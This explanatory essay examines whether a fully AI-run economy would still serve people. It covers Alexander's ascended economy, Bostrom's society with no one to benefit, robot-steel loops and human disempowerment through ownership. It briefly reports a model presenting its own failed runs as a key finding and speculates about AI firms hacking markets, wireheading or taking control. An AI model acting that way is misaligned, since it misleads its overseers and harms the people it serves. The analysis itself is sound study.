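# Fully AI-run economies and whether markets would still serve people

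## What the scenario is and what markets measure

In a fully AI-run economy, AI systems and robots do all the production and management. People may still own the firms and buy what they make, in which case life could be very comfortable. The worry is that firms could instead keep selling to one another, with output and share prices rising, while people get little or nothing out of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case as a Disneyland with no children, and the phrase is now used for the whole scenario. The scenario raises an old question about markets in general, which is what connects making money to improving people's lives, and whether that connection would hold if people no longer did the work.

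Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* tells the story through a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves the human race, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants that profit for the sake of something else.

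Now the company replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection). Robots replace the workers, and a program that can run a business replaces the chief executive. These changes all make sense if the aim is profit. Next, a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm takes over the shares. The car buyers disappear too, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Alexander then imagines the same thing everywhere, with automated banks lending to automated companies that supply other automated companies. Such an economy could open mines, lay railways and build robot factories, with all the usual signs of growth, but it would be "utterly pointless".

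Alexander did not expect this future, and thought that superintelligent AI would probably upend things before anyone could build an economy around it. The story is still a good place to start, partly because it joins two changes that are easy to mistake for one. A company that wants more profit has a reason to replace its workers and its chief executive. It has no such reason to get rid of its customers, and a board cannot dismiss its shareholders. Cost-cutting at the battery company therefore doesn't explain why the soccer mother disappears from the story.

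### Labour, management, ownership and buying

"AI runs the economy" can mean at least four things: automated labour, automated management, automated ownership and automated buying. They have different causes, and as of December 2026 some are much further along than others.

Labour is the part of the scenario that is furthest along. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents got the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the top score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, which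 Anthropic launched in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same comparison.

The year's progress is startling, but Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that 41.3% is not a share of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and any project that required dealing with other people, and their final set covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. The score also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 design job. Every project begins with a brief from a client, and the client is assumed to be human. A perfect score would therefore show that AI can do the work, but not who wants it done.

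Results on ordinary office work are less impressive. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, do regularly, and marked the output as they would an employee's. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the criteria on average, which still counts as failing because a person has to find and fix the other 35%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard. But Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model now usually gets it right first time, and Epoch has partly automated it. AI seems to automate labour one task at a time, with little visible effect until nobody needs to check its work on a task.

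Automated management means that software decides what a firm should do, as well as doing it. Alexander pointed out that a ride-hailing app is already an automated company at its core, with people around it doing public relations and marketing. A few AI agents now run small shops, with human backup. But current models are weakest at the judgement that managers need. In an experiment it ran at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then it presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who made the same mistake with a sales report could ruin a product line.

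Deciding where capital goes is different from owning the profits. Trading programs have made such decisions for years, but who owns the profits has hardly changed, because the law doesn't recognize AI owners. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that AI agents lack the legal identity and registration that people and companies have. They describe two ways to fill this gap. Lawmakers could require each agent to have a registered person or company behind it who answers for what it does. Or they could give agents legal personhood, as they once did with corporations, and then an agent would need assets in its own name for a court to seize. Only legal personhood would make AI agents owners in the full sense.

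Until that happens, a retired teacher whose pension sits in an algorithmic fund is still an owner, however little the teacher knows about the holdings. Alexander made the general point by calling people the "stockholders of last resort": companies may own companies that own other companies, but somebody put in the first money, and the chain should end with that person. (Alexander added "is this right?", and the doubt is fair. A chain of claims can end in a human being who has no practical say over anything along it.)

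Buying by AI also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, an agent buys for a person. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that can use a web browser by typing and clicking, in January 2025, and Hadfield and Koh expect such systems to act as proxy consumers, choosing or paying on a person's behalf. The agent's goals may differ from the person's, but if it orders a family's groceries, the family still eats them. In the strong form, which Alexander's truck example assumes, no person's wish lies behind the purchase.

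Someone could create a non-human buyer deliberately. Alexander imagined a mild case in which a philanthropist sets up an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research and leaves it to run. The charity would be a final buyer, but it would matter only in proportion to its money. If it held 0.1% of the total, the other 99.9% of demand would still come from people. On this view, the distribution of money determines whom an automated economy serves, and the number of machines has no direct effect.

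### Profit, share price, GDP and consumer surplus

Suppose the battery company sells $10 million of batteries a year and spends $5 million on materials and $3 million on wages. Its profit, the revenue left after costs, is $2 million. If robots that rent for $1 million can do the workers' jobs, profit rises to $4 million, while the same customers get the same batteries at the same price. But the $3 million in wages was also income for the workers' households. Profit rises when a firm serves its customers better or when it stops paying people, and you can't tell which happened from the profit figure alone.

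A share price is the market's estimate of what the company will pay its owners in future, marked down for delay and risk. In the simplest case, where investors expect a constant payout D every year and want an annual return r, the price is D/r. An expected $5 a year at a required return of 5% makes a share worth $100. If investors become convinced that robots will double the payouts, the price rises to $200 that day, before any robots arrive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) states that value in corporate finance means future cash flow that someone can appropriate. A benefit that the owners cannot charge for adds nothing to the price, and neither does anything that happens in the owners' lives after they are paid. Alexander gives the extreme example of a company whose goal is to maximise shareholder value, which is a different goal from keeping the shareholders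 alive.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of everything that a country produces for final use in a year. Economists split it by type of buyer:

GDP = C + I + G + NX

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases and NX is net exports (exports minus imports). Together they make up final demand, the purchases at the end of a supply chain. Investment means new machines, buildings, software and additions to inventories. Buying shares does not count because it only transfers ownership.

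GDP does not separately count intermediate goods, which firms buy to use in their own products. If a battery company sells a battery to a carmaker for $8,000, and a consumer buys the finished car for $35,000, GDP rises by $35,000, not $43,000, because the car's price already includes the battery. The same rule applies to services. If two automated firms each sell the other $1 million of computing, use it all within the year and sell nothing else, they have $2 million in combined revenue but add nothing to GDP.

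An economy without human customers would still show output in the statistics, because GDP includes investment (I). When the battery goes into a $150,000 truck that an automated haulage firm buys, statisticians enter the full $150,000 as investment because the truck is a machine that will last for years. GDP rises by more than four times as much as it did for the car, even though no household has bought anything. Machines that firms build to make more machines also count as final goods under this definition. Consumption and government purchases could both fall to zero and GDP could keep growing, with investment making up all of it.

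GDP is also a gross measure, which means it doesn't subtract the value of machines that wear out. If an economy produces only machines, and builds $100 billion of them a year while $100 billion of its older ones wear out, its GDP is $100 billion even though its stock of machines hasn't grown. Net domestic product, which subtracts the wear, would be zero, but it is seldom the number in the headlines.

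Consumer surplus, the most a buyer would have paid minus the price, comes closer to what people get out of a purchase. Suppose a client would pay up to $300 for a design and finds a freelancer who charges $200. The surplus is $100. If an AI agent does equally good work for $20, the surplus is $280. The client is $180 better off, but spending on design, the part that enters GDP, has dropped from $200 to $20. The client may spend the other $180 on something else. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect for their 240 projects as "autoflation," the percentage by which the whole bundle gets cheaper when the buyer takes the cheapest adequate worker, human or AI, for each project.

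Consumer surplus counts only wants that people can pay for, which is a serious weakness in this scenario. Suppose the same client loses their job to automation and can now pay at most $30 for the design. At a price of $20, the surplus falls to $10, even though the design is just as useful as before. A person with no income has no measurable surplus, whatever they need.

### What prices carry and what they leave out

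Economists value prices because each one combines many people's wants and costs into a single number that a stranger can act on. If more parents want electric cars, the cars' prices rise, carmakers order more batteries, and battery makers pay more for lithium. The mining company then digs more lithium, without anyone there needing to know why demand has risen. Under fairly demanding conditions, the resulting trades leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

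Market prices depend on what buyers choose, so it matters who is choosing. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of damage that a faulty AI agent could do when buying on someone's behalf. It may buy its owner the wrong things, which is no different from the owner making a mistake. Or, if many agents err in the same direction, their purchases may move prices until they no longer reflect how much people want one thing relative to another. In a large market, independent errors cancel out, as when one agent buys too much oat milk and another too little, but the errors of a million copies of the same model that all favour one marketplace do not. Agents could also benefit consumers. They would make shopping much easier by comparing every offer in seconds, and in one economic model that Hadfield and Koh cite, the agents' mistakes lower prices so much that consumers end up better off.

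An externality is an effect on other people that the price of a transaction leaves out, such as the damage to a village downstream when a lithium mine pollutes the river. Neither the mine nor the battery maker pays for that damage, so batteries are too cheap and firms make too many of them. Alexander worried that automated firms would cause more of this kind of harm than today's firms. People want companies to make money without harming others, which is hard to measure, while making money is easy to measure. Regulators try to cover the difference with rules, and companies look for loopholes. Alexander expected more capable companies to find more of them.

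A lost job is mostly not an externality in this sense. When the AI agent undercuts the freelancer, the freelancer loses through the lower price and the client gains from it. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and do not normally treat it as a market failure. Automation could therefore leave people without an income even in a market that works exactly as the textbook describes, so the usual remedies for market failure, such as a tax on pollution, can't be counted on to help them.

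How worrying an automated economy is depends on four questions. The first is who the final buyer is. A supply chain that ends in a household, or in a government that answers to voters, serves somebody, whereas one that ends in another machine may not. The second is who owns the economy, meaning who receives the payouts and can spend them. The third is what remains scarce. Ruan lists energy, land, minerals, computing equipment and human attention among the things that could stay scarce after intelligence becomes cheap, and income will tend to go to whoever controls them. The fourth is what the chosen metric leaves out. Profit leaves out the wages that someone used to earn, GDP does not distinguish a family car from a truck that serves a mine, and consumer surplus leaves out everyone who has nothing to spend.

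## Bostrom's society with no one to benefit

In Alexander's battery story, machines replace people one role at a time until even the last buyer is a machine. Bostrom had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in the 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, and again in chapter 11 of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's economy has plenty of workers and buyers, but they are digital minds. Bostrom worries that competition among them could remove whatever made their lives worth living, and eventually their consciousness.

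### From copying to consciousness

The argument starts with whole-brain emulations, programs that reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. The economist Robin Hanson, who has worked out their economics in the most detail, calls them "ems". Training a human accountant takes years, but anyone with the hardware could copy an emulated one almost instantly. Suppose the hardware and power to run each copy cost $1 an hour and accountants earn $30. Each new copy brings its owner $29 an hour, so owners keep making copies until the wage falls to about $1. This is a Malthusian economy, in which the population grows until income barely covers subsistence.

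A human can't live on a machine's subsistence wage. Bostrom imagined that most biological humans might end up as idle rentiers, scraping by on savings or state subsidies. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, calls this possible but not especially likely. People with some capital should do quite well, as long as nobody takes it and their population doesn't grow too fast.

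Owners will mostly copy the minds that earn the most, and they can edit them too. Small differences in copying rates are enough to change the whole population. A commenter on the reading guide imagined that 99% of minds make one copy of themselves a year, while the other 1% average 1.1 because they make an extra copy every ten years. The 99% double every year and the 1% multiply by 2.1, which is 5% more, so the 1% become the majority in about 95 years, even if nobody wants that result. This requires copies to inherit the habit of making extra copies, which is nearly automatic with software.

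Outside work, people make art, tell jokes, fall in love and play games, all of which may have helped our ancestors survive or find mates. But if these activities don't make a digital accountant better at accounting, a version that skips them gets more done on the same electricity. Bostrom called this the "all work and no fun" scenario in a 2004 paper.

The workers might still enjoy the work, but Bostrom says we don't know whether they would. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from the book that a blog reprinted in 2017, owners can adjust an emulation's mood, and those who want the highest return will choose whichever mood gets the most work done. That might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation's life could be close to paradise, or an anxious fixation on not making mistakes. People today rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, but this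 may not carry over to emulations. Human minds evolved on the African savanna, where cheerfulness may have been useful partly because it advertised good health and good prospects.

The last step is the loss of consciousness, and Bostrom described two ways it could happen. In the 2004 paper, a mind hires a specialised program to do its arithmetic because that is cheaper, then others for planning and conversation, until only a bundle of services remains. In the book, the cause is redesign. Pleasure and pain motivate animals, but an artificial agent might work better with an explicit utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and AI built from scratch might never be conscious. Bostrom summed up the result as "A Disneyland with no children", a rich and technologically advanced society "with nobody there to benefit".

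The argument's later steps are weaker than its first. Falling wages follow from ordinary economics once minds are cheap to copy. Whether consciousness would disappear depends on unsettled questions about what it is and what it does. Bostrom presented a society with no one to benefit only as an extreme case.

### No humans, or nobody at all

Bostrom's Disneyland contains no welfare subjects, meaning beings whose lives can go well or badly for them. Later writers have often used the phrase more narrowly, for an economy that no longer benefits humans. It also appears in discussions that have little to do with consciousness. Raemon (2022), in *Takeoff & Takeover*, put a slightly reworded version of the passage at the start of a collection of essays on when and how AI might take control. Alexander's automated economy is ambiguous in the same way, because it is "utterly pointless" only if none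 of the programs running it is a welfare subject.

The two claims come apart as soon as we ask separately about humans and AI systems:

| | AIs are welfare subjects | AIs are not welfare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans benefit** | Good if the AIs' lives also go well; otherwise people live off mistreated workers | Machines are tools, and what matters is how people share the output |
| **Humans do not benefit** | Terrible for people; overall it could be anything from wonderful to worse than nothing, depending on the AIs' lives | Bostrom's Disneyland: plenty of output and no one it is good for |

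All four economies could have the same GDP. Big Think's *Automation Nightmare* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who gives the world without consciousness a value of zero and counts it among the worst possible outcomes. But a world with conscious beings can have a value below zero. Bostrom also imagined an emulation on a steep treadmill whose next break will be its death in 49 years, and who wishes it had never been born. An economy of billions of such workers would be worse than one without consciousness.

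Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that the cell in which humans benefit and AIs are welfare subjects, which might look like the best outcome, would be very hard to reach safely. Developers have to avoid both building AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration, and these aims conflict. Confining a system, monitoring it closely and rewriting its goals are sensible precautions with a dangerous machine, but they could be mistreatment if the machine has interests of its own. According to the reading guide, AI minds in Bostrom's economy might be much like slaves, and their owners might select them for liking it. Selecting workers who like serving doesn't obviously solve the problem.

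It is also unclear which AI systems have welfare that matters morally. The usual test is consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose podcast carried the interview, warns that looking only at subjective experience could lead to a catastrophic moral error. Bostrom's definition of a society with no one to benefit allows for this, since it excludes beings "whose welfare has moral significance" as well as conscious ones. An economy of unconscious machines could therefore still contain beings who benefit from it, and anyone measuring welfare in it first has to decide whose welfare to count.

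### Would selection remove consciousness?

If consciousness comes with certain kinds of thinking, such as planning and keeping track of one's own mistakes, a competitor can't drop it without getting worse at the job. But if it depends on some peculiarity of how brains are built, an engineer looking for a faster design could remove it without noticing. This could happen even if being conscious put a system at no disadvantage, because selection doesn't protect a trait that makes no difference to earnings.

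Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It argues that human values evolved through Malthusian competition, the same process that Bostrom feared might destroy them. If harsh competition produced friendship and curiosity once, it could do so again among AIs that need to cooperate and explore.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, objects that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need the real thing. It could work out that acting friendly pays, or that investigating something new pays, and do so as a strategy. Evolution had to give humans the feelings because our ancestors couldn't do those calculations. This seems right to me as far as friendship goes,

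 but an AI that fakes friendship might still be a welfare subject. The objection bears on which human values would survive, and says much less about whether anyone would be left.

Selection may also not eliminate all minds that value enjoyment. They can work as hard as their rivals while there are still resources to claim, and enjoy themselves afterwards. Until then, their only disadvantage is the resources they use to maintain this preference, which could be tiny. The plan fails if the competition never ends, or if rivals can take what these minds have saved.

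The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this problem in a talk about whether good values can compete, even in a future where AI does what its makers intend. He considers competition from "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. One commenter guesses that there is about an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, so leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The advantage matters because a civilisation can spend some of its resources on art if holding territory is easier than seizing it, but otherwise has to match the locusts' efficiency or stop them.

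### Could anyone stop it?

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a world government or a dominant AI. It could change what is profitable without having to run the economy, for example by taxing minds built only for work and subsidising those that live fuller lives.

If consciousness disappeared in one recognisable step, regulators could ban that step, provided they had a test for it. Gradual loss is harder to police. Suppose a mind gives up 1% of what it values with each upgrade, in return for a large gain in speed. Each trade looks reasonable, but after 100 upgrades the mind has 37% left, and after 500 it has less than 1%. An inspector would have to understand the software well enough to object to an upgrade that almost everyone wanted.

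Commenters on the reading guide argued about whether something short of a singleton would be enough. One proposed giving votes and a basic income to each family of copies instead of to each copy. A mind that copied itself a thousand times would then have to split one vote and one income among them, which removes much of the reward for copying. Others replied that somebody would have to enforce the rule against families that grew powerful by breaking it, and an authority able to do that everywhere would be a singleton. Another commenter expected a society rich enough to build emulations to take ethics more seriously than people do today. Someone replied that shared principles aren't enough, because people also have to coordinate to act on them. A singleton also has a serious drawback, because if it has bad values, no competitor is left to correct it.

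### Who might live there instead

Hanson questions whether the world of emulations would be so bad. In a passage quoted in the reading guide, he compares people who recoil from it to parents who disown a child. Foragers criticised farmers, and farmers criticised industrial society, so he argues that we should look closely at what these descendants enjoy and take pride in before rejecting them. This is a good answer to the complaint that their lives would be strange, but it doesn't address the last step of Bostrom's argument, where nobody is left whose point of view we could take.

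Alexander did accept that competition would remove everything unproductive, but looked for something that might survive in the patterns of the economy itself. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a blog post that Alexander labelled as descending into "total crackpottery", imagines an economy of tiny, very fast agents that act almost entirely on reflex. From outside, their trades would look more like a new kind of physics than like business. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, some patterns can copy themselves. Perhaps patterns in the economy could do the same, then evolve and eventually become intelligent, while every agent kept maximising its earnings.

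Alexander offered this only as a faint hope, and the new minds might fall into a Malthusian trap of their own. They would be made of the economy's transactions but wouldn't own or buy anything in it, so no price would reflect what they wanted.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the opposite of a society with no one to benefit. They argue that digital minds could get far more welfare than people do from the same resources, and call such a mind a "super-beneficiary". They list nine ways this could happen, several of them simple. Digital minds could need less energy to stay alive. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

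Other routes depend on what makes a life go well. If pleasure is what matters, human brains may be a poor design for it. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution had reason to make pain more intense than pleasure. Engineers could redress the balance. If getting what you want is what matters, they could build minds with wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. (Some philosophers would refuse to count a want like that.)

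An economy that did nothing for humans could therefore contain much more welfare than today's world. But even if such minds are possible, as Shulman and Bostrom argue, a market wouldn't necessarily produce them. An employer pays for a worker's output, so it would have no reason to choose a blissful AI accountant over an unconscious one that did the same work for less money. Somebody would have to want these minds to exist for their own sake, and pay for them.

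If digital minds did exist, people could be in trouble even under fair rules. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which governments might introduce to support people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds also qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money according to who benefits most wouldn't help people either, because it would fund a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. In a democracy, digital minds could also easily outvote humans.

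Their compromise is to give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who cares only about total welfare would get almost everything they want. Humans could do very well too, because digital minds might make the world enormously richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's total wealth.

The main difficulty is making the deal last once humans are a tiny and comparatively slow minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and will design their successors to want the same. They acknowledge the objection that these minds would consent because someone had engineered them to. People teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many would balk at editing a child's genes to guarantee that respect.

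## Two robot companies that sell only to each other

In Bostrom's economy, competition alters the minds taking part so that nobody is left to benefit. Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay describes a simpler case that requires no minds. One company makes mining robots out of steel, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The robot maker accepts money or steel, and the mine accepts money or robots. The two could go on trading whether or not anyone else wanted either product, and Alexander imagined them "tiling the universe" with steel and robots.

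### The loop's accounts

Alexander gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each robot mines 3 tonnes of steel a year (ignoring the smelting), a new robot takes 10 tonnes to build, and a tenth of the robots wear out each year. A mine with 1,000 robots produces 3,000 tonnes, which the robot maker turns into 300 new robots. A hundred old ones wear out, so the year ends with 1,200. The stock grows by 3/10 − 1/10, or 20% a year, and after ten years there are 1,000 × 1.2¹⁰ robots, about 6,190.

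Suppose steel costs $1,000 a tonne and a robot costs $10,000. In the first year the mine sells $3 million of steel to the robot maker and spends all the money on robots. GDP is $3 million, because only the robots count towards it, as investment. Net product, a more careful measure that subtracts $1 million for worn-out robots, is $2 million. Both figures look healthy, even though households have bought nothing.

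The same mine could support people instead. If its human owners take 2,000 tonnes a year for cars and saucepans, the remaining 1,000 tonnes make 100 robots, just enough to replace the ones that wear out.

| | All steel goes into robots | Owners take 2,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption, year 1 | $0 | $2 million |
| Investment, year 1 | $3 million | $1 million |
| GDP, year 1 | $3 million | $3 million |
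| GDP, year 10 | $15.5 million | $3 million |
| Robots after ten years | about 6,190 | 1,000 |

GDP is the same in both columns in the first year. By the tenth year, it is five times as high in the economy that gives people nothing, so that economy looks more successful when judged by GDP.

But putting everything into robots is pointless only if nobody ever draws on the output. If the owners wait ten years and then start taking 2 tonnes per robot, they get about 12,400 tonnes a year instead of 2,000, and in under two years they make up for everything they went without. Saving for a pension works the same way. During those ten years, someone who saw only the companies' books couldn't tell whether they had patient owners or none.

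If the mine will never pay anything out, its shares are worthless to investors however many robots it has, unless someone can break it up and sell the robots. Companies in a permanent loop could therefore have a share price of zero even as their output grew rapidly, if investors understood what they owned.

### Why nobody would build one

Alexander thought there was a good reason not to expect such loops. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other companies. The next ones could sell to those companies, and so on. Every company should therefore exist, directly or indirectly, because a person wanted something. A rich enough person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would want to.

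Alexander's argument is convincing about how companies start, but less so about what they do later. Suppose the mine began by selling 2,000 tonnes a year to carmakers and 1,000 to the robot maker, so that it exists to serve drivers, as the argument requires. Then the drivers lose their jobs and stop buying cars. Normally the price of steel would fall and the owners would close part of the mine. But a manager told to expand, and not told whom to serve, could send the spare 2,000 tonnes to the robot maker, and the mine would be growing at 20% a year. Nobody would have had to finance the loop from scratch, because mines already buy machines and the companies that make them already buy steel.

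A mine and a robot maker couldn't sell only to each other, because robots also need chips, motors, rubber and electricity. Each of these has to come from another supplier that wants steel or robots in return. The more companies the group includes, the easier it is for them to trade only with each other. It would be easiest if the group included all of heavy industry, where machines already make most of what other machines need.

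Alexander's other reason for optimism is the owners. His shareholders of last resort should notice that they are getting nothing, and they could tell the mining company to pay them.

### How it could happen anyway

Alexander could imagine a loop forming by accident, citing two pricing programs that had once raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. He said he didn't know enough to judge whether a self-sustaining economy could arise that way, but guessed that one would be enough.

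Someone might also create a buyer with preferences of its own, like Alexander's automated charity for mathematics. If it started with 0.1% of the money, it would have little influence at first. But suppose it reinvested everything at the mine's 20% a year, while people spent all their returns and their wealth stayed level. After about 38 years, the charity would own as much as everyone else combined. A machine that never spends its money has this advantage over people, who mostly want to spend theirs. Mathematicians would benefit only if the charity started spending. Otherwise, it would be a closed loop despite its stated purpose.

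The third possibility is that the economy slowly drifts away from what people want. Alexander imagined a hundred layers of companies between a supplier of raw materials and the people at the end, with each layer slightly "skew" to what the one below it wants. If each layer keeps a fraction *f* of what people wanted, then *n* layers keep *fⁿ*. After 100 layers, about 37% is left if each layer keeps 99%, and less than 1% if each keeps 95%. Alexander's real example was a proposal for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time that light takes to cross the Atlantic, though he wasn't sure which human's needs that served.

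Economists have argued about this multiplication for decades, usually as it applies within a single firm. Oliver Williamson used it in 1967 to explain why firms don't grow forever, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015). In their example, 90% of the top boss's instructions reach the next boss intact and 95% of those reach the worker, so 85.5% survive. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, including one in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing and an owl turned into a recognisable cat.

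The eighteenth person never saw an owl, but a company can check what it receives. It can therefore do better than the formula, which assumes that each layer loses about the same share and that nobody ever puts anything back. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, an analysis of 215 departments, found that bosses' control over how people worked hardly carried over from one level to the next, while control over results passed through three levels with little loss. Markets rely mostly on results. A carmaker needn't care how the battery factory is run if the batteries hold their charge, and it can send back the ones that don't. This catches faults that the buyer can measure, but it doesn't stop the factory from polluting a river, and it doesn't help if the carmaker has misjudged what drivers want.

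Supply chains are also much shorter than a hundred layers. Antràs, Chor and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows*, calculated how far 426 American industries were from final use, counting 1 for an industry that sells only to final buyers. The average was 2.09. Petrochemicals had the highest figure, 4.65, though that is an average over many routes, some of them longer. Even if each layer kept 95%, five layers together would keep 77%.

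A short supply chain doesn't show that there is a person at the end of it, because final use includes investment. On this measure the robots in Alexander's loop score 1, the same as family cars. The steel scores 2, which is about average for an American industry, even though the loop serves nobody.

Automation could make each layer less faithful. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 language models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, the best models of last spring had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. If losses continued at that rate, only 24% would survive 100 rounds. The damage came from a few severe errors, which are easier to catch than a steady drift if anyone is looking. Newer models may make fewer of them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found similar distortion in text that models translated back and forth, but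 tighter instructions and less random output reduced it.

Errors don't have to accumulate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake by generating several answers at each step and taking a vote. This worked because each step had a right answer and the errors were sufficiently independent. But a hundred companies using the same model could all misjudge their customers in the same way, and a vote would then confirm the mistake. Alexander's drift is a real danger where nobody compares the end of the chain with the beginning, but the 37% figure is arithmetic and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

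A company's original goal could also cause harm. Alexander worried that a superintelligent company told to maximise shareholder value might destroy South America if that was profitable, or even accept the end of humanity if automated funds could replace human investors. Or it might hack the stock market to raise its share price without producing anything. He compared this to wireheading, in which an animal or a machine stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. In one of his more hopeful endings, the companies take over the stock market, set every share price to infinity and never do anything again.

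### Who owns the ore?

The economist Robert Murphy replied within a month in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), written for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), which publishes free-market commentary. He began with two objections that he called "mere quibbles". He wrote that no loop can run forever without losing something, and that the two companies could both stay in business only if a robot always had the same value as a given amount of steel, which would mean a return of zero.

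In this illustrative example, ore and energy come in from outside, so the loop breaks no law of physics. Investment can also earn a return while the price of robots stays constant. An investor who spends 10 tonnes of steel on a robot has, a year later, 3 tonnes of steel and nine-tenths of a robot. Together these are worth 12 tonnes, a return of 20%.

Murphy's main objection is much stronger. Somebody owns the iron ore, and robots can't make trillions of copies of themselves if people own the raw materials and refuse to sell. In the example, the ore's owners could charge the mine up to 2 of every 3 tonnes of steel before the stock of robots began to shrink. If they charged exactly that and used the steel themselves, they would turn the first column of the table into the second, without having to understand robots or pass any laws.

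He also made a more general argument, drawn from the nineteenth-century economist Carl Menger. Vineyard land is valuable because people enjoy wine, and in general the price of a raw material depends on what final customers will pay for the goods made from it. On this view, machines can only acquire resources by first giving the original human owners something they want.

In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, the blog post that accompanied Murphy (2016), a reader asked what would happen if robots ignored property rights. Murphy replied that a robot might go crazy and kill everyone, but that this wouldn't be an "ascended economy". The reader then asked what would happen if robots were so good at supplying people that they lawfully bought up all the land and ore.

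Murphy answered by comparing robots to enslaved people in 1855, who could have come to own a separate economy only if their owners had chosen to free them. He added that humanity needn't worry if somebody in 2300 wants to let robots stop taking orders and go explore the solar system. The reader wasn't satisfied, and I think he or she had the stronger argument, because people could spend their capital bit by bit and end up living on charity without anyone breaking a law or choosing that result. Another reader pointed out that robots working in space would be the first to occupy it and the best placed to defend it, so declaring that people own the asteroids might have little effect.

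Even if robots own nothing, Murphy's reply depends on what the owners do with their property. Suppose a retired teacher owns the ore through a pension fund that an AI manages. The fund receives 2,000 tonnes of steel a year from the mine, and the AI uses it to buy more robots because they return 20%, more than its other options. The loop grows exactly as it did when nobody owned the ore, even though the teacher owns everything that Murphy says people should own.

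The teacher could order the fund to pay out, if the teacher understood what was going on and the fund obeyed. Beren Millidge doubts this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Even today, investors with shares in hundreds of companies know little about any one of them, and in practice their rights protect them only from the worst abuses. AI managers could be quicker and better informed than any human board, and would work in new industries that their investors barely understood.

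Millidge also expects people's share of the wealth to shrink. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but within 100 to 200 years they hardly mattered. The growth was in factories and railways, and much of the profit went to newcomers who had started small and reinvested. If existing owners lose 1% of their remaining share to newcomers in each round of growth, after 100 rounds they have 37% of their original share, by the same arithmetic as Alexander's layers.

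L Rudolf L, a writer on AI, has argued almost the reverse. As Alexander summarises the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so whoever is rich when AI takes over all the work will stay rich. The two predictions differ over whether newcomers can still acquire capital and who those newcomers would be. Millidge expects AI agents to build up capital of their own, but as long as the law doesn't let them own anything, whatever the old owners lose must go to other people.

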